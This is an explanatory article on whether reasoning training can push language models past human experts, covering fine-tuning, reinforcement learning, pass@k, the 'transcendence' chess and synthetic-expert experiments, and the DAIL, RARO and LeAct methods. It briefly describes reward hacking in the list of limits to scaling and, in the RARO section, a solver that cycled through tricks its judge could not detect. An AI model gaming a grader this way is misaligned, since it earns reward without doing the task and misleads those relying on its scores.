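# Can reasoning training push AI models past human experts? Demonstrations, feedback and the limits of scaling

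## How reasoning models are trained and what counts as passing human experts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers start with a model that can already continue text and train it further on problems in mathematics, programming and, more recently, office work. In this stage, called reasoning training, the model learns by imitating good solutions, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), or both. OpenAI's o1 brought the approach to wide attention in 2024.

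People supply much of the material for reasoning training, such as problems, solutions, answer keys and corrections. Whether a model can become better than those people depends on what they give it and on which people it is compared with.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers build a reasoning model from a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. Given the text so far, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model it built from this base. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions some of the time. But nothing in a base model's training favours answering questions,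 so when given an exam question, it may well continue with another one.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on expert demonstrations, which are solutions or sequences of actions produced by a skilled person or system. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and better set of texts. At each position in a demonstration, the training procedure computes a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the expert's token, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that penalty. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, good examples are laborious to write, their errors carry over into the model, and human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that would help a model learn. The paper also argues that a model that copies human reasoning is "inherently capped" by the human examples.

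In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems without being shown worked solutions. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training tasks to the labs, describe a cycle in which the model makes one complete attempt at a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well. The grader can be an answer key, a set of unit tests for code, a program that checks formal proofs, a person, or another language model. Someone still has to supply problems whose answers the grader can check.

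DeepSeek tested how well reinforcement learning works without prior fine-tuning. It had the base model make 16 attempts at each question and rewarded correct final answers and use of a fixed layout. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. However, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning (partly on a selection of the model's own outputs), and more reinforcement learning. AIME scores after these stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%.

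Other developers train their models in much the same order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, identifies the sequence in the reports on the Qwen3 models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a family of open models, describes reinforcement learning that starts from fine-tuned versions of those models.

The contribution of each training stage varies widely. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports how a compact NVIDIA model scored after each stage on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The model started at 130 points out of 600, then reached 280 after fine-tuning and 291 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore produced nearly all of the improvement, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero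 improved without any. The reason for the difference is fairly clear, since the demonstrations came from a stronger AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the compact model started far behind it. The compact model stayed below its teacher on the olympiad problems (48.5% of the points against 55.3%) but slightly outscored it on another programming benchmark (71.6% against 69.5%).

### One problem, three signals

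Suppose a model answers 52 when asked how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The correct answer is 46.

In fine-tuning, the model receives a worked solution, such as "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both. The total is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46." The model is trained to predict every token of this text, so it has plenty to learn from. But the text follows the expert's reasoning, and training doesn't use the model's own answer of 52. If the model tends to forget to subtract the overlap, the demonstration corrects this only indirectly, by making the subtraction more probable next time.

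Under reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which is a single score for the final result, the model receives a 0. An attempt that ended in 46 would have received a 1. The score is based on the model's own attempt, but it carries at most one bit of information. An arithmetic slip and a misreading of the question both get a 0, and a trace that reaches 46 through two errors that cancel out gets a 1. A process reward, which scores each step, would help locate the error by giving credit for the 33 and the 19 but not for the sum.

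Rich feedback includes more than a score. Here it might be the comment "Both counts are right, but adding them counts 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 twice." This comment identifies the error but leaves the model to fix it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming equivalent, an error message that reports a division by zero, the line where it occurred and the input that triggered it.

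Hübotter and colleagues compare training methods by how much information the training signal carries, whether it concerns the model's own attempts, and where it must come from. Demonstrations are informative, but they require a strong teacher and show someone else's path to the solution. Checking the model's answers requires no teacher and concerns its own attempts, but provides little information. Feedback such as error messages combines these advantages, at least in principle. The model must still apply what it learns to new problems, where no feedback is available. To achieve this, Hübotter and colleagues use self-distillation, which trains the model to reproduce without feedback what it does when it can see the feedback. The feedback must also be correct, which is easier to guarantee for a crashed program than for a critic's opinion of an essay.

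### Pass rate and pass@k

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

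$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model with a 5% pass rate on a problem has a probability of $1-0.95^{16}$, or about 56%, of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. With 64 attempts, the probability rises to about 96%.

In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, draw a larger number of attempts $n$ (they used 200), count the $c$ that pass, and compute

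$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ straight into the simpler formula gives a result that is too low on average.

An average pass rate can hide large differences between problems. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. If every problem had had a pass rate of 28.8%, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. But on three problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples, the pass rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. At a pass rate of 0.5%, a hundred attempts have only about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

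To get the success rate that pass@k measures, someone must also be able to recognise the successful attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them, but only 44.5% were solved when the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability was the only one submitted. High pass@k therefore shows that the model can produce a solution, but not that a user would get it. This matters for judging reasoning training because training can raise the pass rate on problems the model already solved occasionally without enabling it to solve new ones.

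### Three bars

"Superhuman" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues ask "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", and published answers differ widely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, uses skilled adults. Its scale runs from the 50th percentile of that group through the 90th and 99th to "outperforms 100% of humans", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. *From AGI to ASI* sets the threshold for superintelligence above what large, well-coordinated groups of experts could achieve.

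For the question of passing experts, three bars are enough: the typical professional, the best individual expert, and the best result humanity has produced.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compares models with typical professionals. It collected work tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and graders compared the models' output with the professionals'. In 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. The win rate is an average over many people and tasks, so a model that won 60% of the comparisons would be better than the typical practitioner on average but might still lose nearly every comparison with the leading tax lawyer on a hard tax case.

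Outperforming the best individual is much harder than outperforming the typical professional. At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI model was far better than a typical professional but still lost to the best human contestant. It competed in the heuristic division, where contestants spend ten hours improving their score on one open-ended problem, and finished ahead of eleven of the twelve human finalists, all among the strongest competitive programmers in the world. The twelfth, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5% higher than the model, as GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports.

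A year later an OpenAI system beat all the finalists. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score. He stressed that this was only a guess, but it illustrates the difference between the best individual under a time limit and the best that people can produce without one. On an open research problem, the third bar is the existing literature, and an AI system clears it by finding something no person had found. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing relies.

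Whether a model passes a threshold also depends on how much work it is allowed to do before its final score. The compact model that Ficek and colleagues trained scored 291 on the IOI 2025 problems with single attempts, well short of the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. With the same weights, it scored 468 when it could generate up to 200 candidate programs per round, submit ten, and revise based on the scores over five rounds. This stayed within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

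### The forecasting question

With more demonstrations, problems, feedback and compute, a model's performance may pass some bars and level off below others, and this can vary by task. For example, its training curve might approach an asymptote, the level it would reach with unlimited compute, that is above the typical professional's performance but below the best specialist's.

*DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task where a grader can evaluate the result effectively, however hard the task is for humans. It says this requires hard questions, a reliable grader and enough compute. For tasks such as writing, where a reliable grader is difficult to build, it calls scaling reinforcement learning an open challenge. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was more guarded in 2025. It saw room to scale reasoning training further, but thought growth by many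 orders of magnitude unlikely. Developers had been multiplying the compute for this stage by ten every few months, and at that pace it would soon match the largest training runs overall, whose compute was growing about fourfold a year. The group allowed that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast even then.

Four things could stop the climb:

- Problems: a model learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail or all succeed, and developers may run short of varied problems in between.
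- Reward accuracy: where the grader makes mistakes, a model can earn a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.
- The compute curve: each tenfold increase in training compute may add fewer points than the last, until the curve flattens below the bar in question.
- Cost: even on a curve that still rises, the next tenfold increase may be more than any developer can pay for.

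## How a model can outperform the experts it imitates

Of the three training signals, expert demonstrations seem the least likely to help a model surpass the experts. A model that learns to reproduce what people wrote should apparently do no better than they did, an objection DeepSeek raised in its report on R1. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an even lower limit in a post that Willison (2024) quotes, comparing consulting an AI to "asking the average data labeler", meaning the people who write example answers for it. David Silver, a reinforcement learning researcher who left Google DeepMind to found a startup, has argued that only reinforcement learning can produce AI that surpasses human knowledge (Fortune, 2026).

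The objection is correct if the model gives each answer exactly as often as its sources do and all the sources are equally likely to answer any given question. If either condition fails, the model can outperform every source.

### Sampling and voting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. If $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the experts, $\hat f$ is the trained model and $R$ is the average reward on a set of test questions, transcendence means

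$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

They start with an ideal case in which every expert is equally likely to answer any question and the model has unlimited data. The model then learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. If it picks its answers with those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

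An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so here the objection holds however much data the model sees.

The result can change if the model favours its most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. At a lower temperature, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to 1, which shifts weight towards the most probable answer. Near zero, the model gives that answer every time. This is also the answer with the most support among the experts, so the result is in effect the same as taking a vote among them.

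Suppose 40% of experts answer a question correctly and 20% choose each of three wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 40% of the time. This rises to 57% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.25, and approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. The correct answer needs more support than any single wrong answer, but not a majority.

On this one question, the model ties with the experts who knew the answer. It outperforms every expert when different experts know the answers to different questions. If each expert gets 40% of a long exam right, and the votes on every question split as above, the model answers every question correctly.

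Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert. They give two cases where it does. In one, a single expert knows every answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread across all the possible answers, so the correct one remains the most probable, and a model trained only on this expert outperforms the expert. In the other, several specialists each know one area perfectly and guess at random elsewhere. With five specialists and ten possible answers per question, the correct answer gets 28% of the averaged probability and each wrong answer gets 8%. On an exam covering the five areas equally, each specialist would score 28%, while a model that always chose the most probable answer would score 100%.

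In these examples the model chooses once per question. When a language model writes a long solution, temperature acts on one token at a time, so the vote is over the next token and affects the final answer only indirectly.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human chess players, whose ratings measure their skill. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and made three training sets, containing only games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500, all amateur levels. On each set they trained a small language model to predict the next character in a game's written record. They gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

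At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the rating formula, the first model would be expected to take more than 90% of the points in a match against the best players it learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model showed this advantage. The third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them at any temperature.

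The improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, the low temperature raised the first model's chance of winning after a move by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the way weak players often play reasonably well until one serious mistake loses them the game. If different players make different mistakes, the vote removes most of them.

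Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who slips often, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than slips. The 1500-rated player presumably lacks some knowledge that the 2000-rated player has, and voting can't supply it. As a check, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position, and found less variation in the datasets with higher rating caps. The measure covers only positions common enough to compare, mostly from the beginning and end of games. The two successful models also stopped at about the same rating, so the third model's failure might instead reflect the limit for a small network playing without a board.

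The experiment is good evidence that a model can beat every player it imitates, but not that it can come up with new chess ideas. Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### When experts share an error

Voting works only if the experts' mistakes differ. Suppose 40% of experts answer a question correctly and the other 60% all hold the same misconception. A model that samples answers in proportion to how often experts give them is right 40% of the time, but a model that always gives the most probable answer is never right. More data from the same experts would only raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

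A misconception can win a vote without being the majority view. If 5% of experts know the answer to a hard question, 30% make the same plausible mistake and the rest spread their votes across other answers, the mistake gets the most votes. A vote is therefore most likely to fail on questions that only a few people can answer, which are also the ones where the best specialist has the greatest advantage.

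Who writes the most about a subject also matters. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the people who say the most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience are sometimes the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as if they were facts.

### Three routes past the sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the ways an imitator can outperform its sources into skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each one with simulated experts in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Each expert held a mixture of true and false beliefs and wrote paragraphs stating them. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs, then had it complete sentences such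 as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is". Because the world was fictional, the model couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere.

Skill denoising is the voting effect from the chess experiment. It requires experts who write about the same things and make independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's, as the theory predicts.

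Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. It can work even with a shared misconception, because the text on a given subject comes mainly from people who don't hold it. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model sampling in proportion can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g$ is the probability that text about $x$ comes from that expert. In other words, whoever is better on a question should tend to be the one who writes about it.

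If a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on an exam that covers both fields equally. If both write equally about everything, a model that samples answers in proportion to how often they appear in the text also scores 60%. But if 90% of the text on each field comes from its specialist, the model scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$. It doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the proof that plain sampling can't outperform the best expert assumes that all experts are equally likely to answer every question, which is no longer true here.

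In the experiment on selection, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, and Abreu and colleagues varied how strongly the experts kept to subjects they knew. With enough experts and strong enough specialisation, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. But the false beliefs were again substitutions of one entity for another, and Abreu and colleagues don't describe planting the same false belief in many experts. Voting may therefore have contributed to the result, which makes the experiment a weaker test of shared misconceptions than the theory requires.

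In skill generalization, a model answers questions that no single expert can. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer received, but neither knows which award the film's writer won. The model can answer if it has learned to combine facts, which requires training data with enough varied examples of combination. Abreu and colleagues explain this requirement in terms of simplicity. Memorising every two-step answer takes one entry per answer, whereas storing each fact once and combining facts as needed takes one entry per fact, plus a fixed overhead. Once the examples sufficiently outnumber the facts, combining is the simpler solution, and a model biased toward simple solutions will learn it.

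This worked only partly in practice. After training on 80,000 two-step examples that each stayed within one expert's knowledge, the model correctly answered 34% of the questions that spanned two experts, against 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate person before answering helped much more, bringing accuracy above 60%. Writing down that step splits a question no expert could answer into two that individual experts could, so the model has to select existing knowledge rather than generalize. Reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps, and this result suggests one reason why that helps them use knowledge from many people.

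### The best individual and the best human result

How much each of the three routes helps depends on what "superhuman" means. Cunningham distinguishes four meanings, in which a model has a smaller error than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person over all questions, or the best person for each question. He argues that a model can easily achieve the first three by reducing noise and combining expertise. The fourth needs something more, such as connecting what different people know or finding patterns that people miss.

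An imitator can therefore realistically outperform the best individual over a broad range of questions, since nobody is a leading lawyer, doctor and programmer at once. Outperforming the leading tax lawyer on tax law is harder, because votes from weaker lawyers could outnumber those for the best answers unless the leading specialist supplies most of the text on the hardest cases. Developers can arrange something like this by choosing whose solutions to train on. The single-expert proof suggests that they could then get a model that performs roughly like that specialist without the random slips.

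Removing slips can matter a great deal in long tasks. An expert who gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no checking, completes 200 steps without a mistake about 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 82%. A model that makes fewer slips could therefore finish a long argument that none of its sources would have finished, even though each step was one they might have taken. The advantage is smaller when the model is compared with humanity's best results, because people have usually had years to correct one another's slips.

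To pass that third bar, a model must produce something its sources collectively lacked. Denoising and selection mainly recover what some of them already knew. Generalization can produce new combinations, which may include some valuable discoveries. But Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that isn't in the data in any form.

Some missing knowledge cannot be learned from existing text by any method. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models trained on historical text against 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and found that their knowledge generally did not extend past their cutoff dates. Combining older texts, or taking a vote among them, would not reveal most later events. Old records can, however, contain the evidence for a law of nature that nobody had yet recognised.

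*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about AI risk, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars without understanding the laws behind them. A model that had to predict his next entry would do better the more accurately it could predict the planet's motion, so training would favour whatever in the model captured that motion. Brahe's own understanding would not limit this process. The argument shows that imitation has no ceiling in principle, but not that training will find the laws.

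*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a language-model-style network that was trained on planetary orbits and learned to predict them accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that what a network learns about planetary orbits depends on how many past positions it receives. With a long history, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Johannes Kepler did. With only the last two positions, it learned a Newtonian model, which makes sense because two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, and these are enough to predict its next position using Newton's laws. So training on prediction alone can lead a network to the deeper law, but here the researchers already knew the law and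 could choose a history length that suited it.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for this kind of discovery. He accepts that they have mastered finding statistical patterns and are rapidly mastering formal proof, but says they can't generate new explanatory hypotheses. His main example is general relativity, which Albert Einstein developed when there was little observational data to learn from. AI systems have nonetheless produced major new results. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This clears the third bar on an important problem, but it doesn't settle Zahavy's point, because he accepts that models are getting good at proofs. It also doesn't show what imitation alone can do, since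 the models' training included reinforcement learning.

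## Turning experts' worked solutions into training

A model has to learn from experts before it can outperform them. But if the model already reasons step by step, fine-tuning it on solutions written by experts often makes it worse. Researchers have therefore looked for less direct ways to use these solutions, and the method they choose affects how capable the model can become.

### Why copying can make a model worse

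People write solutions for other people. A mathematician who writes "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and then gives the result expects readers to fill in the algebra, and doesn't mention the two approaches that failed first. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that imitating experts' solutions fails because they are written this way. A reasoning model tries things and goes back when they don't work. Fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert's text teaches it to state results it hasn't derived and to stop checking itself.

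In their experiments, a model fine-tuned directly on expert solutions did very well on its training problems but worse than the original model on new ones. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) found a related effect in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A small model fine-tuned on GPT-5's solutions solved 40.7% of the puzzles whether it could write 256 tokens or 4,096, apparently because it had learned to answer straight away.

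In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also blame token-by-token imitation, which they find overfits long demonstrations. They instead break an expert's solution into a sequence of actions. The model reasons in its own words before each action and earns a reward for choosing one similar to the expert's.

Copying works much better when the demonstrations come from another AI model. Nearly all of the improvement on olympiad problems in the compact NVIDIA model described earlier came from fine-tuning on a stronger model's output. But the best models have no stronger model to learn from, so developers need to use what people have written to teach them something they can't already do.

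### Rewriting the solution in the model's own words

Mendes and colleagues' method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), first turns each expert solution into text that the model might have written itself. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem and the expert's solution, while a second copy, the student, receives only the problem.

For an ordinary chat model, asking the teacher to work through the problem as if for the first time, without skipping anything, is enough. In one geometry problem, the expert treats an angle as acute without saying why, and the rewritten solution proves that it is. Reasoning models were harder to handle because the teacher kept mentioning the reference solution and rarely corrected itself. With these models, the student proposes each token, and the teacher substitutes its own for any token to which it assigns a probability below 0.8.

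Rewriting creates a new problem. A teacher that knows the answer can bend its argument to get there, for instance by ignoring the irrational part of a result that doesn't fit. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues add a third copy of the model, which sees only a list of numbers and expressions from the expert's solution, without the reasoning that connects them. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next. Training pulls the student towards the teacher and pushes it away from the third copy, by minimising

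$$\sum_t \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{T}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{NR}}) \Big]$$

over the tokens $t$ of the rewritten solutions. Here $M_\theta$ is the student, $M_{\mathrm{T}}$ the teacher and $M_{\mathrm{NR}}$ the third copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.1, so the pull is much stronger than the push.

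The method needs little data. Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 417 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. They trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team. They report gains in pass@128 of up to 31%. For Qwen2.5 they give exact scores, in percent:

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
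|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

The largest gain in this table is 22% in relative terms, or seven more AIME problems out of 60. But pass@1 fell slightly on two of the three tests, so the expert solutions helped the model solve more problems over repeated attempts without making it more reliable.

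The Qwen3 models matched their earlier pass@128 with about half as many tokens. The first version of *Didactic to Constructive* reported a two- to fourfold saving. Mendes and colleagues later changed the test so that models that ran out of tokens were forced to give an answer.

DAIL also seems to need a fairly capable starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, stayed at 24% pass@128 on BeyondAIME. Outside mathematics, Qwen2.5 improved at solving mazes, but its total score on HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, stayed at 0.16.

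### Training against a judge

For many tasks, such as analytical writing, there are plenty of expert examples but no answer key. Cai and colleagues use the examples to train a judge. In their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a single language model plays two roles:

1. As the solver, it reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the judge, it sees this answer next to the expert's, unlabelled, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.
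3. The judge earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, in most of the experiments, 0.55 for a tie. The solver earns 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning improves both roles at once.

The solver never has to reproduce the expert's wording, so it can reason in whatever way works. Half of the judge's comparisons use answers from earlier in training. Without them, the solver cycled through a few tricks that the judge could no longer detect.

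Cai and colleagues tested RARO on about 131,000 Countdown puzzles, the roughly 103,000 mathematics problems in DeepMath, and about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt that might have led to each poem, and also compared the model's poems with the originals. The scores below are percentages, and the second column gives the best result among the other methods that learn only from demonstrations.

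| Task and model size | Untrained | Best alternative | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | not possible |

RARO beat the best alternative by 13.7, 8.2 and 19.1 percentage points. On DeepMath, it achieved about 60% of the improvement that an answer key makes possible, which is a good result for a method that never checks an answer. The poetry gain looks large because the alternatives did so badly, and the model still lost three-quarters of its comparisons with the poets. GPT-5 judged the poems, and its verdicts may not match those of human readers.

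### Experts that give no reasons

Some of the strongest experts are programs that give no reasons for their choices. A poker solver can compute a nearly perfect strategy for a small game, but its output is only a list of how often to fold, call or raise in each situation. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply the missing reasoning.

For each situation, the model reads a loose description of the solver's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations of why it is right. Yang and colleagues then test whether each explanation helps the model find the solver's action. If $x$ is the situation, $y$ the action and $z$ the explanation, the score is

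$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

The score is above zero if the explanation makes the solver's action more probable than the model's own unaided reasoning does. The two best explanations with positive scores go into the training data, and the model learns to write the explanation followed by the solver's exact strategy. The improved model then writes new explanations for the next round, with up to three rounds in total. Explanations are kept because they lead the model to the right action, and they needn't describe how the solver works, since it never reasoned in words.

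The selection matters a great deal. In the dice game Liar's Dice, Yang and colleagues measured exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from a player. Exploitability was 0.439 for a model trained without the scoring step and 0.019 after one round with it.

Reasoning was most useful in games too large to memorise. In a simplified form of poker with about 4,000 situations, a model that learned the solver's strategy without explanations beat LeAct, with an exploitability of 0.003 against 0.016 (lower is better). With about 80,000 situations, LeAct did better, with 0.092 against 0.498. In a larger poker game with around a billion situations, LeAct won about 0.06 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet) from each of two models trained in other ways.

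Yang and colleagues also tried a task in which a simulated robot arm stacks cubes. The experts were three leading AI models, and Qwen3-8B learned from their successful runs. On 20 tasks that none of the experts had fully solved, Qwen3-8B put 57.8% of the cubes in the right place, compared with 49.2% for the experts.

The student outscored its expert teachers here, but the comparison favours the student. The 20 tasks were the ones the teachers had failed, so the teachers would probably score somewhat higher on a fresh set of attempts. On the 26 tasks the teachers solved, LeAct lowered the student's average score on single attempts from 54.5% to 35.3%, although its best-of-64 score rose from 82.3% to 88.5%.

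### Can the objective reward beating the expert?

A model trained to imitate experts can outperform them by averaging out their errors, even if nothing in its training rewards doing so. Developers would have more reason to expect a model to outperform experts if its training objective gave a higher reward for beating the experts' answers than for matching them. None of the three methods has such an objective.

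RARO rewards the solver for matching the expert rather than for doing better, even though the solver earns 1 for winning a comparison and only 0.6 for a tie. This is because the judge is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, whether or not it is the better one. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p$ when it picks an answer. Picking earns it $p$ on average and a tie earns it 0.55, so a well-trained judge picks only when $p$ is above 0.55. The solver then earns $1-p$ on average, which is less than 0.45. If the judge can't tell the answers apart, it declares a tie and the solver earns 0.6.

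The solver therefore does best when its answers are indistinguishable from the expert's. A recognisably better answer lets the judge identify the solver just as a worse one does. Real judges are imperfect, and early in training a judge may well favour an answer that improves on the expert's, but the judge's training works against this.

The experiments do little to settle the matter. Cai and colleagues discarded the Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve, and DeepMath's expert answers are the correct ones, so the expert has a perfect score on both tests, which no model could beat. Only in the poetry test could a model do better than the expert. A model that imitated the poets perfectly should win about half of its comparisons with them, so a win rate of 25% is well below even what the objective allows.

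LeAct trains the model to give the expert's action as high a probability as possible. This is only a small limitation in poker, because the solver's strategy is already close to perfect. In the cube-stacking task, an explanation gets full credit if it leads the student to move the same cube as the teacher and place it within a centimetre of the same spot. An explanation that leads to a cleverer move with a different cube gets at most 0.1. The training gave no credit for improving on the teachers, so any advantage the student had on the 20 unsolved tasks must have come from applying what it learned to new problems. Deng and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it rewards similarity to the expert's actions. DAIL trains the model to match a copy of itself that has read the expert's solution, so it also has no way to favour a better solution.

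In reinforcement learning with an answer key, by contrast, the reward doesn't depend on the expert, so an attempt that succeeds where the expert would have failed earns the full reward. But the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and demonstrations can help with that.

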